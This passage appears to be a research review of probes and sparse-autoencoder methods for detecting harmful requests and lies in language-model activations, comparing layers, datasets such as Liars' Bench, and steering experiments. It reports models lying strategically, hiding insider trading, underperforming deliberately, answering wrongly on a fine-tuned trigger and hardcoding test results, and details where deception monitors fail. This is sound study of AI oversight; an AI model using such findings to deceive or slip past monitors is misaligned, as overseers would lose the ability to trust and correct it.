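A flat AUROC curve can also hide differences that would matter in use. Averaged over the 12 models, the better projection method beat the simpler one by only 0.007 AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 79.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 70.6% for the simpler method. Detection rates at two layers with almost the same AUROC could differ by as much.

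Harm is harder to detect in agents, because an action can be dangerous even if no message looks harmful. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might pay the right amount to the right recipient, but without permission. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained probes to classify whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. They measured macro-F1 on six benchmarks. This metric combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages the two scores.

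In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the probe's macro-F1 rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 (61% depth), and then fell by less than two points, to 79.0 at the last layer. The paper's explanation is that middle layers carry more abstract meaning, which later layers convert into next-token predictions. A more elaborate classifier that combined several layers scored 85.3 using only layers up to 22, and adding the last 14 layers raised its score slightly, to 86.2.

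### A detector built on sparse autoencoders

The probes so far learned from labelled examples of harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, instead built a detector that learns only from safe examples and flags whatever differs from them. It works on SAE latents:

1. Run the model on safe examples and record the residual stream at the last token of its response.
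2. Train an SAE with 16,384 latents on these activations.
3. Sort the safe examples into clusters with similar latent values, and keep the latents that are active most often.
4. For a new example, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences from the cluster's average value, over the latents kept in step 3.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ(x) − μⱼ|

where zⱼ(x) is the value of latent j, μⱼ is its average in the nearest cluster, and the sum runs over the latents that the detector keeps. A high score means that the example is unusual.

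For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues chose a fairly late layer in each model because they thought safety-relevant features had formed by then but the activations had not yet narrowed towards the next word. They later tested this choice in three models by training a new SAE at each layer and measuring detection of adversarial attacks from HarmBench. The layer from the main experiments is in bold.

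| Model | AUROC at each tested layer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 8: 0.924; 12: 0.913; 16: 0.800; 20: 0.802; 24: 0.799; **25: 0.956**; 28: 0.785; 30: 0.921 |
| gpt-oss-20b (24 layers) | 4: 0.924; 8: 0.932; 12: 0.927; 16: 0.896; 18: 0.924; **20: 0.966**; 22: 0.842; 23: 0.861 |
| Gemma 4 26B (30 layers) | 8: 0.940; 12: 0.963; 16: 0.934; 20: 0.807; **25: 0.828**; 29: 0.930 |

The chosen layer was the best in Llama 3 (78% depth) and gpt-oss (83% depth), but among the worst in Gemma 4, where layer 12 (40% depth) was best.

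The jump in Llama 3 from 0.799 at layer 24 to 0.956 at layer 25 is more likely to come from the detector's settings than from a change in what the model represents, since one layer usually alters the residual stream only slightly. Chen and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the number of retained latents at the chosen layer, then kept both fixed at every other layer. At layer 25 of Llama 3, keeping 100 latents instead of 400 lowered the average AUROC over three kinds of unsafe text from 0.937 to 0.702. The tuning therefore favoured the chosen layers, which may explain their lead in Llama 3 and gpt-oss. In Gemma 4 the chosen layer did badly despite the same advantage, which makes that result more convincing.

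Even there, the weak score comes from the detector's rule for spotting unusual examples. The SAE latents still contain information about harm in a form that a linear probe can read. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe, with labels, on the SAE latents at layer 25 of Gemma 4. Averaged over the three kinds of unsafe text, its AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.856 for the unsupervised detector and 0.961 for a linear probe on the raw activations.

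The common rule that safety information sits at mid-depth implies that harm is readable in the middle layers and less readable elsewhere. The results mostly support the first claim, provided that the researcher picks a suitable method. The flat curves and the strong results from Gemma 4's early and late layers contradict the second. A middle layer is a reasonable first guess for a detector, but no substitute for trying several layers.

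### Could wording explain the scores?

The probes score highly at nearly every depth, but they may be detecting wording rather than harmfulness. If harmful and harmless prompts use different words, early layers can separate them before the model has processed the meaning of the request, so we would expect accuracy to vary little with depth.

A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts using cues unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this cue before fitting the probes, but others remained. Even a randomly chosen direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 across the 12 models, after the ranking was reversed wherever the AUROC was below 0.5.

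XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, provided a partial check on whether the probes mainly picked up alarming words. If they did, they should have done poorly at telling HarmBench prompts from XSTest prompts. Their average AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.961 for telling HarmBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, which counts against a simple alarm-word explanation. But it is odd that XSTest was easier than Alpaca when it was supposed to be harder, and its prompts may differ from the harmful ones in style as well as in meaning.

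The SAE-based detector did much worse on a similar check. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources absent from the detector's training data, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models and was below 0.5 in three of them. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar harmless examples, raised the AUROC to at least 0.962. Without such labels, the detector's scores depend heavily on how unfamiliar the text is. The detector may also respond to refusal, because its safe training examples include the model's refusals of HarmBench attacks.

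Jiao and Anderson ran the strictest test of the wording objection. They compared pairs of agent trajectories in which all messages and the final action were character-for-character identical. The pairs differed only in the schema of the tool that the agent called, the text that tells the agent what the tool does and what inputs it takes. One version left out part of that text. They measured how often a method gave the unsafe member of a pair the higher score, so random guessing would give 0.5.

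The normal outputs of three guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, were no more accurate than chance. A direction read from the last token's activations was right in up to 94% of pairs inside the guard models and 98% inside general-purpose models. To check that the direction was not just responding to a shortened schema, Jiao and Anderson made the same cut to a tool that the agent never called, and accuracy fell to near chance. The activations must therefore reflect a relation between the action and the tool's description, which a list of suspicious words could not capture.

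The test covers a narrow kind of danger, and the direction may represent a mismatch between a call and its tool more than harm itself. The direction was nearly orthogonal to the one for openly harmful content in most layers of the two general-purpose models tested. A probe that detects dangerous requests well may therefore miss dangerous tool use, just as a refusal probe may miss harm.

Wording and other quirks of the benchmarks probably still inflate the scores on ordinary trajectories. Jiao and Anderson's Qwen3-4B probe had an average macro-F1 of 80.7 when it had trained on part of each benchmark, but 62.6 on benchmarks it had not trained on. The curve that peaks at layer 22 comes from the first setting, so it may partly reflect how well each layer identifies the benchmark. The matched pairs avoid that problem, and their signal was also strongest in intermediate layers and declined towards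 the last. The evidence for mid-depth layers is therefore stronger for dangers that depend on how an action fits its context than for requests that are recognisable as harmful from their wording.

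## Deception: probes at different depths and for different lies

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. To train a deception probe, researchers need examples in which a model says something it believes is false, and they usually get them by telling the model to deceive. The resulting datasets differ in what the model deceives about and why, and these differences often matter more than which layer the probe reads.

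### A peak at about two-thirds depth

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) probed six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 48 layers. Two were versions that DeepSeek had trained further to reason. Each model was asked to write a short, persuasive argument for one answer to a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The prompt allowed the models to put persuasiveness before accuracy. An argument for a wrong answer counted as deceptive.

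A logistic probe at each layer classified arguments as deceptive or honest from the last token's activations. Accuracy was near 50% (guessing) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model, and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and about 90% in the 7B reasoning model. Many of the harm probes in the previous section did well from the early layers onward. The low early accuracy here suggests that simple word cues were less useful for detecting deception, perhaps because the deceptive and honest arguments shared a format and a persuasive style.

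This is a narrow kind of deception, because the model is following an instruction to argue a case and may not have learned that the answer is wrong. The peak could show where the model represents that an argument supports a false claim, even if the model does not intend to mislead.

Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry this information. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model. The count doesn't imply a hundred separate concepts of deception, since good and bad arguments differ in many correlated ways. But it does mean that a probe has many directions to choose from, and one that works on its training data may not work on another kind of lie. (Whether any of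 them drives the model's behaviour is a separate, causal question.)

### The Apollo probe and the choice of layer

Much of the later work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers then give it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". They leave out the end, which would make the statement true or false, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. The probe reads one layer and scores a response by averaging over its tokens.

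Apollo tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test. It reported AUROCs above 0.96 and said the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) traced part of that detection rate to an error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies caught in a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2% but didn't affect the AUROCs.

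According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo warned in its own paper that a small change, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer had much less effect on AUROC. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, varying the prompts, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation in AUROC, while the pair of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%.

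These percentages understate the importance of depth. In Gemma, the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 (48–74% depth), which left out the early layers where Boxo and colleagues' probes failed. They also scored each probe on a mixture of three datasets, so if a deeper layer helps with one kind of lie and hurts with another, the two effects partly cancel.

### What Liars' Bench tests

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, makes it possible to look at kinds of lie separately. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models: Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B (80 layers each), Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) and Mistral Small 3.1 24B (40 layers). An answer is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. There are seven settings, though not every model has data for all of them:

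- **Instructed deception:** a system prompt tells the model to lie about a simple fact.
- **Convincing game:** the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human.
- **Insider trading:** the model hides that it traded on inside information.
- **Harm-pressure choice:** in a harmful context, the model picks a different answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject from the one it normally gives.
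- **Harm-pressure knowledge report:** in a similar context, the model denies knowing an answer that it has shown it knows.
- **Gender secret:** researchers fine-tuned the model to know the user's gender and deny knowing it.
- **Soft trigger:** researchers fine-tuned the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt opens with a trigger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives a formal greeting as an example.

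In the two harm-pressure settings, nobody tells the model to lie.

### Two depths, four kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The first was 20% (roughly layer 8), which the benchmark's own probes use, and the second was 66% (roughly layer 26), near the peak in Boxo and colleagues' curve. They trained the probes on examples in the benchmark's style and 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

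The table gives AUROCs for the logistic probe in four settings. The upper-bound probe was trained on half of the test dataset and scored on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Logistic probe, 20% depth | Logistic probe, 66% depth | Upper bound, 20% depth | Upper bound, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
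| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Neither depth is best for every kind of lie. The deeper probe does better on the convincing game, and the earlier one does better on harm-pressure choice. On gender secret, the deeper probe does better but is still close to chance. On denials of hazardous knowledge, probes at both depths rank honest answers above lies. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and ran no significance tests, so small differences mean little and the best layer may be one they didn't test.

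The deeper layer may still contain the information, even though the probe's score on harm-pressure choice falls from 0.64 to 0.31. Reversing the probe's ranking would turn 0.31 into 0.69, slightly better than the earlier layer. But someone using the probe would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse it.

Two problems with the data also affect the table. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's harm-pressure choice answers, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If Mistral's labels are similarly unreliable, that could explain why even the upper bound is low there. The benchmark also has no convincing-game data for Mistral, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Moustafa and colleagues may have passed another model's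 transcripts through Mistral, in which case the top row doesn't measure how well a probe detects Mistral's own lies.

### Denials of hazardous knowledge

The bottom row is the most informative. The transferred probe scores about 0.14 and the upper-bound probe about 0.95, so Mistral's activations contain information that separates these lies from honest answers. The transferred probe fails because the direction it learned from other lies points the wrong way for these.

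The comparison isn't quite fair, because the upper-bound probe reads different tokens. After the model answers, Moustafa and colleagues add the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in the reply "No", and read the activations at the final token. The added question might lead the model to compute something it hadn't computed while answering. But they also trained a probe on their general data that reads this same final token, and on these denials it scored 0.42 at 20% depth and 0.12 at 66%. The change of tokens therefore can't explain most of the gap, which comes mainly from which lies the probe was trained on.

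It is less clear that the information is about lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined the same setting in Llama 3.3 70B and found that 125 of 139 lies are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of 2,000 honest answers are. A detector that only checked whether the reply denies knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore score very well by recognising denials, and a probe that associates denials with honesty would rank most lies as more honest than most honest answers.

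To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that used exactly the same sentence to deny knowledge, which left 494 lies and 729 honest answers for Mistral. At half depth, a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.766, barely above 0.755, the cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions. A direction built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer scored 0.840, and it scored higher than the random directions at all 16 depths tested. Mistral's activations therefore seem to carry some information about whether a denial is false, but less than the upper bound of 0.95 suggests. Even this may be an overestimate, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions and a probe may detect the topic.

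The Llama results also show how much a probe's score can change with depth. The layer-20 scores below are the benchmark's published scores. Al Zami and colleagues obtained the layer-40 scores by training a probe the same way at the middle layer.

| Kind of lie, Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 20 (25% depth) | Layer 40 (50% depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
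| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Moving the probe to the middle layer corrects its reversed ranking on denials of knowledge but reverses its ranking on insider trading. Performance on harm-pressure choice also improves with depth in Llama, whereas it got worse in Mistral. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers lose surface features that help with harm-pressure lies, but the Llama results don't fit that as a general rule. Performance also varies within the middle layers, with an AUROC on denials of knowledge of 0.967 at layer 36 and 0.828 at layer 44.

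Even at layer 40, where it ranked the denials well, the probe caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary answers. AUROC only compares answers within one dataset. If all the answers in that dataset get low scores, the lies can rank above the honest answers and still fall below the threshold. A monitor that uses one threshold for every conversation would miss all of them.

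The best depth can also differ between models that have the same number of layers. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction by taking a model's average activation while it played deceptive characters and subtracting its average while it played honest ones. In Llama, the direction's AUROC, averaged across different kinds of lie, was already 0.904 at layer 20 of 80. In Qwen2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, it stayed near chance until 71% depth and then reached 0.852 at its best layer.

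### When probes transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) is a cleaner test of whether probes fail because information is missing or because their direction is badly chosen, since all its probes read the same tokens at the same layer. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-playing lies at layer 15 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B (47% depth) and compared it with probes trained directly on each of three other datasets.

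| Test dataset | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test dataset's own kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, initial report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, later confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the right-hand column used only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, but these held enough information to detect the other lies. Yoo and Skapars then searched for small subsets of these directions that would transfer. A probe trained only on role-playing, but restricted to 8–15 directions chosen by this search, came close to the scores in the right-hand column. The search used labelled examples of the target lies, so it shows that a transferable combination exists but not how to find one for an unknown kind of lie. When Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model choose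 directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading report but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception in the four Liars' Bench models, using the model's replies, token probabilities and activations from several layers. With the most training data and model access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed deception and 0.67 on other kinds of lie. All four models showed this gap. On instructed deception, most of the benefit of activations came from a layer at 97% depth. Adding each earlier layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average, although Mistral gained more. So a late layer is enough to detect a lie that the prompt asked for. On harm-pressure choice, however, adding activations lowered the AUROC, and more training data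 often made transfer worse.

One likely reason is that a probe trained on instructed lies learns to detect the instruction. The results in *Rift* (2026) are consistent with this. *Rift* trained probes at 65% depth in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. Probes also transferred between role-playing and a bluffing game. In every case, the prompt told the model to lie.

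If the reason for lying matters so much, a probe trained on instructed lies might fail on a model that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B fine-tuned to hide a belief or behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, because the probe also scored 0.5 on an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B that was prompted to keep the user's gender secret.

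### SAE latents and dense activations

An SAE might help if it separated deception from the wording and instructions that accompany it. Moustafa and colleagues tested this at layer 31 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B (67% depth). They trained the same types of probe on the model's dense activations and on the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE.

| Kind of lie | Logistic probe: dense, SAE | Upper bound: dense, SAE |
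|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.79, 0.76 |

Using SAE latents didn't fix the transfer problem. With either the latents or the dense activations as input, the logistic probe is near chance on two kinds of lie, and its predictions are reversed on denials of knowledge. Because the probe barely detects lies in the dense activations, its scores are a poor test of what the SAE preserves. The upper bounds are a better test, and they drop by at most 0.03 with the latents. This means the latents keep nearly all of the information that separates lies from honest answers at this layer.

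Gemma 2 27B is not one of the four models that produced the benchmark's lies. Unless Moustafa and colleagues generated new answers with it, they tested their probes on another model's statements, which Gemma 2 may not have believed to be false. The comparison of probe inputs still holds because both columns use the same text, but it may not apply to lies that Gemma 2 generates. The comparison also covers only one layer, so it can't show whether SAEs lose more of this information at some depths than at others.

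## Lying: what probes and sparse features read, and what the model uses

The probes in the previous section show what can be read from a model's activations, not what the model uses when it lies. With SAEs and transcoders, researchers can remove or amplify latents separately, which is a finer causal test than removing a probe's whole direction.

### Splitting a truth probe into latents

Tiwari and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which has 42 layers. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The task comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), where probes predicted this model's answers best at layer 21. Tiwari and colleagues used layer 20 (48% depth), which has a matching Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents.

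Their probe was a truth direction, along which activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. They built it with a 2024 method from Bürger and colleagues that relates activations to whether each statement is true and whether it is negated. The method keeps only the part related to truth, because a probe built without accounting for negation can detect the word "not" instead of falsehood. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the prompt told the model to lie.

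The experiment had five steps:

1. Write the probe's score as a sum over latents. If w is the truth direction, fᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is that latent's direction in the SAE's decoder, then w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).
2. Rank the latents by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|.
3. Rank them again by their effect on the answer. This is the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".
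4. Form groups of equal size: shared latents, which rank high on both lists; probe-only latents, which rank high only on the first; and random latents.
5. Remove a group by subtracting its part of the sum, Σ fᵢdᵢ, from the activation. Then let the later layers run and count how many answers flip.

Step 5 starts from the real activation, so it keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The flips therefore come from removing the latents, not from reconstruction error.

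The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. That is still far more than chance, which would give fewer than one shared latent in the top 100. Removing shared latents flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for probe-only latents and 1% for random ones. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the flips don't reflect garbled output.

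The 27% figure comes from a group of 54 shared latents. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues repeated the test. Over five resamples of the data, shared latents flipped 10.5% of answers and probe-only latents flipped 5.9%. When the researchers ranked the latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

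### Why alignment is a poor guide

A latent that aligns closely with the probe may still add nothing to its score, because it may rarely be active. Suppose one latent has an alignment of 0.9 but a strength of 0 on most statements, while another has an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10. The first usually adds nothing to the score and the second adds 2, but ranking by alignment puts the first one higher.

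Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected latents by how much they contribute to the probe's score, which depends on both alignment and strength. The table compares groups of 16 latents.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
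| Largest effect on the answer, by step 3 | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the 16 latents in the top row. So this probe reads something that the model uses, and removing the latents that contribute most to its score changes the most answers. The experiment supports the claim that a probe's weights alone don't reveal which latents affect the model's answers, which is narrower than the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, suggests. About 82% of answers stayed the same without the truth direction, and the experiment doesn't explain those.

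Removing the shared latents didn't make the model honest either. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these latents supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

The raw counts exaggerate how one-sided the effect is, because the model initially answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. About 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The initial imbalance also suggests that the model was often just inclined to say "True", which makes the task a weak example of deliberate lying.

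Removing a truth signal from attention heads can also make a model less truthful. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the heads of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) in two ways: by how differently they respond to true and false statements, and by how differently they respond to users with correct and mistaken beliefs. Thirteen heads were in the top 15 of both rankings. With those heads' output set to zero, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model seems to need this signal to contradict users, but not to judge isolated statements.

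The overlap with instructed lying was weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, which Tiwari and colleagues studied, 7 of the top 26 heads for agreeing with users were also among the top 26 for lying on instruction, compared with about one expected by chance.

### Latents with deception in their labels

In the experiments described so far, the prompt asked for the lie or a user pushed for it. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied strategic lying, in which a model lies to reach a goal, using an adapted version of the party game Secret Hitler. The prompt makes the model the hidden leader of a minority faction, which wins if the other players elect that leader president. It includes an invented transcript of five rounds, and in the sixth round the other players ask the model directly which faction it belongs to. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

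All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials. The prompt never told the models to lie, but it opened with "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", so the lies weren't spontaneous.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then checked whether SAE latents labelled as being about deception responded to the lies. In a Gemma 2 model, they searched Gemma Scope's labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most examples. Only one latent, labelled as being about secrecy in interactions, responded reliably. They give the latents' numbers but not the layer. Each layer has its own dictionary and numbering, so we can't tell from their result at what depth the labels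 failed.

They also steered more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, with a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The Goodfire SAE they cite reads layer 50 (63% depth). In a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties, the model kept claiming to be a snail whether they turned latents such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. But suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

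There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Turning up a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it previously had not. Turning up a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty-sounding confessions.

### Transcoders and a secret word

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, reported much more success with steering, but on a different behaviour. They studied Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, with a separate transcoder for each layer's MLP. In each of their 100 prompts, the system message contained a random string and an instruction to keep it hidden, and the user then asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. A model that withholds the string is following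 an instruction and doesn't have to say anything false, so the study is about confidentiality more than lying.

They started from prompt words such as "hidden" and "private" and traced the connections from latent to latent up to the output, noting latents whose labels involved secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a latent if steering it changed whether the model revealed the string in at least one prompt.

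Their list has 112 entries, a few of them repeats. Of these, 90 are in layers 0–12, 20 are in layers 22–31 and only two are in layers 13–21 (36–58% depth). The ten latents that appeared in the most prompts have the same gap, with two in layers 7 and 8 and eight in layers 23–31. The model may do little about secrecy in its middle layers, or the search method may produce the gap. Early latents respond to words like "secret" in the prompt, and late ones help to produce words of refusal, so both get recognisable labels. Latents in between may do something more abstract that a person searching for secrecy would skip. Attention heads, which transcoders don't cover, could also carry the decision through those layers.

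Turning down the ten most frequent latents made the model reveal the string in every prompt where it had previously withheld it. This is strong evidence that the latents can control the behaviour, because the model has to copy a random string correctly to count as revealing it. Turning them up gave weaker evidence. The model then withheld the string in 21% of the prompts where it had previously revealed it, but it also revealed the string in half of the prompts where it had previously withheld it. Some of the 21% may be garbled text, because any reply without the string counts as deceptive.

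Turning down two latents, "secrets/confidentiality" in layer 8 and "Obscuring information" in layer 23, was enough to produce most of the effect. It revealed the string in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs drawn from the other eight latents.

The comparison groups don't show how specific the effect is to secrecy, because Lim and colleagues drew them all from their own list of secrecy latents. The steering was also very strong. To turn a latent down, they subtracted five times its original strength, leaving it at minus four times that strength instead of zero. The result shows that pushing these latents hard can break secrecy, but showing that the model normally depends on them would require a gentler test.

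### Are sparse tools blind to lying?

The experiments in *The Secret Agenda* support the conclusion that latents whose labels mention deception work poorly for detecting or controlling this kind of lie. That is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, which calls current safety tools "blind", and the result has at least three other possible explanations.

The labels may be wrong or misleading. A language model usually writes them after seeing texts on which a latent is active, so a latent labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal. A model that lies by saying "I am a Liberal" produces no such text. Other latents in the same dictionary might respond to the lie, but searching the labels for deception would miss them.

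Several results show that SAE latents can carry information about lying when researchers don't rely on labels. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, 16 latents reproduced nearly all the effect of a truth direction. The paper that introduced their task found some latents that were active almost only under truthful instructions at layer 16, and others that were active mainly under deceptive instructions at layer 32. These latents might respond to the instruction rather than the lie. Moustafa and colleagues' upper-bound probes lost almost no performance when applied to latents in Gemma 2 27B.

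DeLeeuw and colleagues also did an analysis without labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and found that SAE activations separated replies that made the trade from refusals. This is weaker evidence about lying, because making the trade isn't the same as lying about it. The latents that differed most in the 8B model concerned quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code, which are topics one would expect in a trade order.

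A second explanation is that the dictionary lacks the right latents. SAE training favors latents that help reconstruct common activations, and a model's own strategic lies are rare in ordinary text. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE steering can beat simpler methods, but it also notes that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to contain every feature.

Tiwari and colleagues found a case where this probably matters. They applied a deception probe for layer 20 of Qwen3-8B (56% depth) to code that passes visible tests by hardcoding the expected results. Only 26% of the probe's score came from the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest came from the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 latents that best explained the reconstructed score changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. An SAE can therefore miss most of what a deception probe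 reads. None of these experiments compared dictionaries trained on different text, so they can't show whether adding examples of lying to the training data would help.

The third explanation is that researchers looked at too few layers. Steering at layer 50 of 80 may come after the layers that determine whether the model lies. Evidence from a smaller Llama model, covered below, places the layers that cause instructed lying between 31% and 47% depth, but this may not hold for a larger model or for strategic lies.

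Of the three explanations, misleading labels have the best support, since latents chosen without labels worked in several models. But those positive results come mostly from lies that were simple or that the model was told to tell. A direct test would be to train one probe on all the latents and another on the full activations, using lies and honest admissions from the Secret Agenda game, and compare them at many layers. If only the probe on latents failed, the claim that latents miss lying would hold for those layers.

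### Where Llama 3.1 8B turns a truth into a lie

Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, include evidence both about what can be read from the model when it lies and about which parts cause it to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told the model to lie in answer to questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They then disabled parts of the model at the fixed tokens between the user's question and the answer. Disabling the MLPs at these tokens affected lying up to about layer 15. Attention brought in the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11–12, and the result reached the last token around layer 13. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate at which the model gives wrong answers by mistake.

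Huan and colleagues also built a direction for lying at each layer. The signal along these directions was strongest in layers 15–30 (47–94% depth), mostly after the layers where their interventions had the most effect. Using signal strength to locate the computation would therefore lead to layers that are too late.

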